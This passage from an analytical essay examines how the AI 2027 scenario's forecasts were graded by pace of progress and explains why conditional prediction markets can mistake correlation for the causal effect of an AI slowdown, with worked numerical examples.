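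A usable condition therefore has to specify the company, the measure, the period for comparison, the deadline and who decides whether it was met. The measure must also still work at the deadline. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project listed signs that would show whether AI was keeping up with *AI 2027*, including an 80% coding time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. But METR already had trouble putting an upper limit on the abilities of a model released that month. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasting model also gives a time horizon of about a year for the same scenario and date, roughly 17 times as long, so the same result could count as ahead of schedule or far behind, depending on which figure is used.

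### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

The February list came from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the most detailed attempt so far to check the scenario. The method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. Speed is expressed as a multiple of the scenario's pace, so if the world takes 12 months to reach a point that the scenario reaches in 8, the speed is 8 / 12, or about 67%.

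They estimated that the world moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025. They judged most of the descriptive predictions, such as unreliable but useful AI agents, to be on schedule. Here are some of the individual results:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
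| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the authors combine the results. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 separate predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the average by category because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. That is sensible, but choosing the weights in 2025, before anyone knew the results, would have left less room for doubt.

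A single measurement can produce two grades, depending on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which AI advances as fast as in the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI software research. One author told a critic on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this speedup directly, and that the grade is low mostly because the authors revised their estimate of the speedup in April 2025. AI Futures Project attributes the revision to a later METR trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and says the grade is arguably too harsh.

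Suppose a scenario predicts that the speed-up will rise from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year, but it actually rises from 1.1 to 1.3 (these numbers are invented). The increase matches the prediction, but measuring from the scenario's starting value would show no progress. The forecaster should get credit for the rate and lose points for the starting value.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found that the world was about one month behind the scenario, with essentially every prediction for August coming true by the end of September. Since the scenario came out in early April, five months of predicted progress took six months. That is 83% of the predicted pace, close to the scenario authors' median of 84%. The writer acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

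### What a pace hides

Grading by pace separates the order of events from their dates. If a scenario correctly predicts that coding agents will first become useful, then speed up research and then alarm governments, it gets something important right even if everything happens two years late. Grading it pass or fail by date would give it no credit for the correct order.

The drawback is that the method can fail to reject a wrong baseline. If every event happened in order but at a tenth of the predicted speed, the scenario would get a grade of 10% and new dates. The method includes a check for whether events are going in a different direction entirely, but no threshold for concluding that the scenario has failed.

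Changing the pace also changes the length of takeoff. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and last about 18 months instead of 12. A further adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a takeoff of two years. Kokotajlo's own forecast at the time had coding automation arriving in 2029 and takeoff lasting about one year. A single multiplier can't represent his view, because he expected a later start and a faster takeoff than the adjusted scenario.

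The political events don't necessarily slow down in the same way. In *AI 2027*, a committee has to decide whether to slow down while China is only months behind. If takeoff lasts twice as long, China may catch up, governments have time to pass laws, and the public has time to react. Someone who changes only the story's dates is applying a probability for a one-year takeoff to a two-year one.

Later grades show how much the pace can change. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, they concluded from METR's assessment that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. If the world covered 24 months of the scenario in the 19 months since April 2025, the pace on this measure was about 126%. A closely related measure had received the worst grade in February.

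This one result doesn't mean that the whole scenario is ahead of schedule. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says the group was broadly right to move its dates earlier, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline rather than a possibility. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that any plan should have a fallback in case AI takes longer.

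Naam objects that the scenario overestimates by more than a hundredfold the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. He acknowledges that its authors used METR's test tasks and knew that real work could be much harder. The objection still matters for grading, because AI could keep pace with the scenario on test tasks while falling further behind it on real work.

Another critic, commenting on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, points out that claims about whether AI shares human goals can't be graded until something goes wrong. These claims largely determine which ending the scenario reaches, so good grades for the revenue and benchmark predictions provide little evidence about the ending.

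In the authors' defence, they thought from the beginning that progress would probably be slower than in the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the title made readers focus on the year more than the team had expected. But if slow progress fits their expectations and fast progress fits their scenario, the pace of progress can hardly count against them.

Their published probabilities make a better test. For example, a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be consistent with Lifland's April 2025 forecast. His Brier score would be 0.49 if the coder arrives by that date and 0.09 if it doesn't. Readers could also grade claims one at a time, as a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* does. The scorecard marks a claim about a lasting American lead in algorithms as wrong, leaves "AGI by 2027" open and lists the intelligence explosion as pending.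 This method gives no overall score, but it keeps the original deadlines.

Scoring each input separately can also show why a forecast failed, which a score for the final date alone would not. Another comment in the forum discussion quotes Scott Alexander's review of an earlier forecast by Cotra. She was close on spending and the price of computing power, but most of the error came from assuming that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243.

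The group's latest forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the group calls for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If companies follow that advice, the condition will not hold and the forecast cannot be scored.

### Markets that cancel their trades

Conditional prediction markets let people bet on what would happen if a condition held. A trader might pay 12 cents for a contract on event S under condition B. If B holds, the contract pays $1 if S happens and nothing otherwise. If B fails, the organisers cancel the trade and return the 12 cents. The price should therefore settle near the traders' estimate of P(S | B).

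The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy. A government would compare the price of a good outcome if it adopts a policy with the price if it doesn't. The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices give only P(S | B). As with Plan A, the government needs to know what adopting the policy would cause, which statisticians write as P(S | do(B)).

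In a market, the difference can make a helpful slowdown look harmful. Suppose AI shows alarming behaviour in 300 out of 1,000 futures. In those futures, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a slowdown and 30% with one. In the other 700, the risks are 4% and 3%. Governments slow AI down in 80% of the alarming futures and 10% of the calm ones:

| | Futures with a slowdown | Catastrophes | Futures without one | Catastrophes |
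| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming | 240 | 72 | 60 | 24 |
| Calm | 70 | 2 | 630 | 25 |
| Total | 310 | 74 | 690 | 49 |

In this example, a slowdown reduces the risk of catastrophe by a quarter in both kinds of future. The overall risk would be 11% if governments slowed AI in every future, compared with 15% if they never did. Yet a contract that pays $1 after a catastrophe should cost about 24 cents (74 / 310) in the market conditional on a slowdown and only 7 cents (49 / 690) in the market conditional on no slowdown. A minister who treated the difference in price as the effect of a slowdown would wrongly conclude that slowing down more than triples the risk.

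In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration in progress was more likely if AI could beat people at month-long research projects. Success at those projects would be evidence that AI had become more capable, but training an AI narrowly to pass the test wouldn't necessarily speed up progress.

An experiment with two coins, which Hanson describes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, showed that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organisers would reveal which type coin B was a day before trading closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and refund bets on the other.

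Traders bid much more for B, even though A was more likely to land heads. Buyers of B expected a refund if it turned out to be the tails coin, so they had little to lose. Once the organisers revealed B's type, the prices became accurate.

Hanson accepts that prices can mislead in this way, but only if new information arrives after traders set the price and before the decision. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing clearly when the decision will happen. This would work in the slowdown example. If everyone knew before trading that AI was behaving alarmingly, the prices would be 30 cents with a slowdown and 40 cents without one, which correctly favours slowing down.

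Those conditions would be hard to meet during takeoff. Much of the relevant evidence is inside AI companies, which may keep it secret. A slowdown may also result from many decisions by several companies and governments. Hanson suggests running a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options, but traders would have little time to set a sensible price if takeoff lasted a few months.

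Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise approve. A commenter replied that the market's prices would then have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the slowdown example supports this. Blocking 5% of slowdowns at random would raise the ordinary no-slowdown price only from about 7 cents to 8 cents. A contract valid only after a random rejection would cost about 32 cents, compared with 24 cents for one valid only if the slowdown went ahead, so traders could see that slowing down helps.

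But a random rejection would happen in only about 16 of the 1,000 futures, and the organisers would cancel the trades in all the others. Traders would have little reason to research a bet with a 98% chance of being cancelled. A government would also be unlikely to let a lottery block a slowdown that it believed would prevent a catastrophe.
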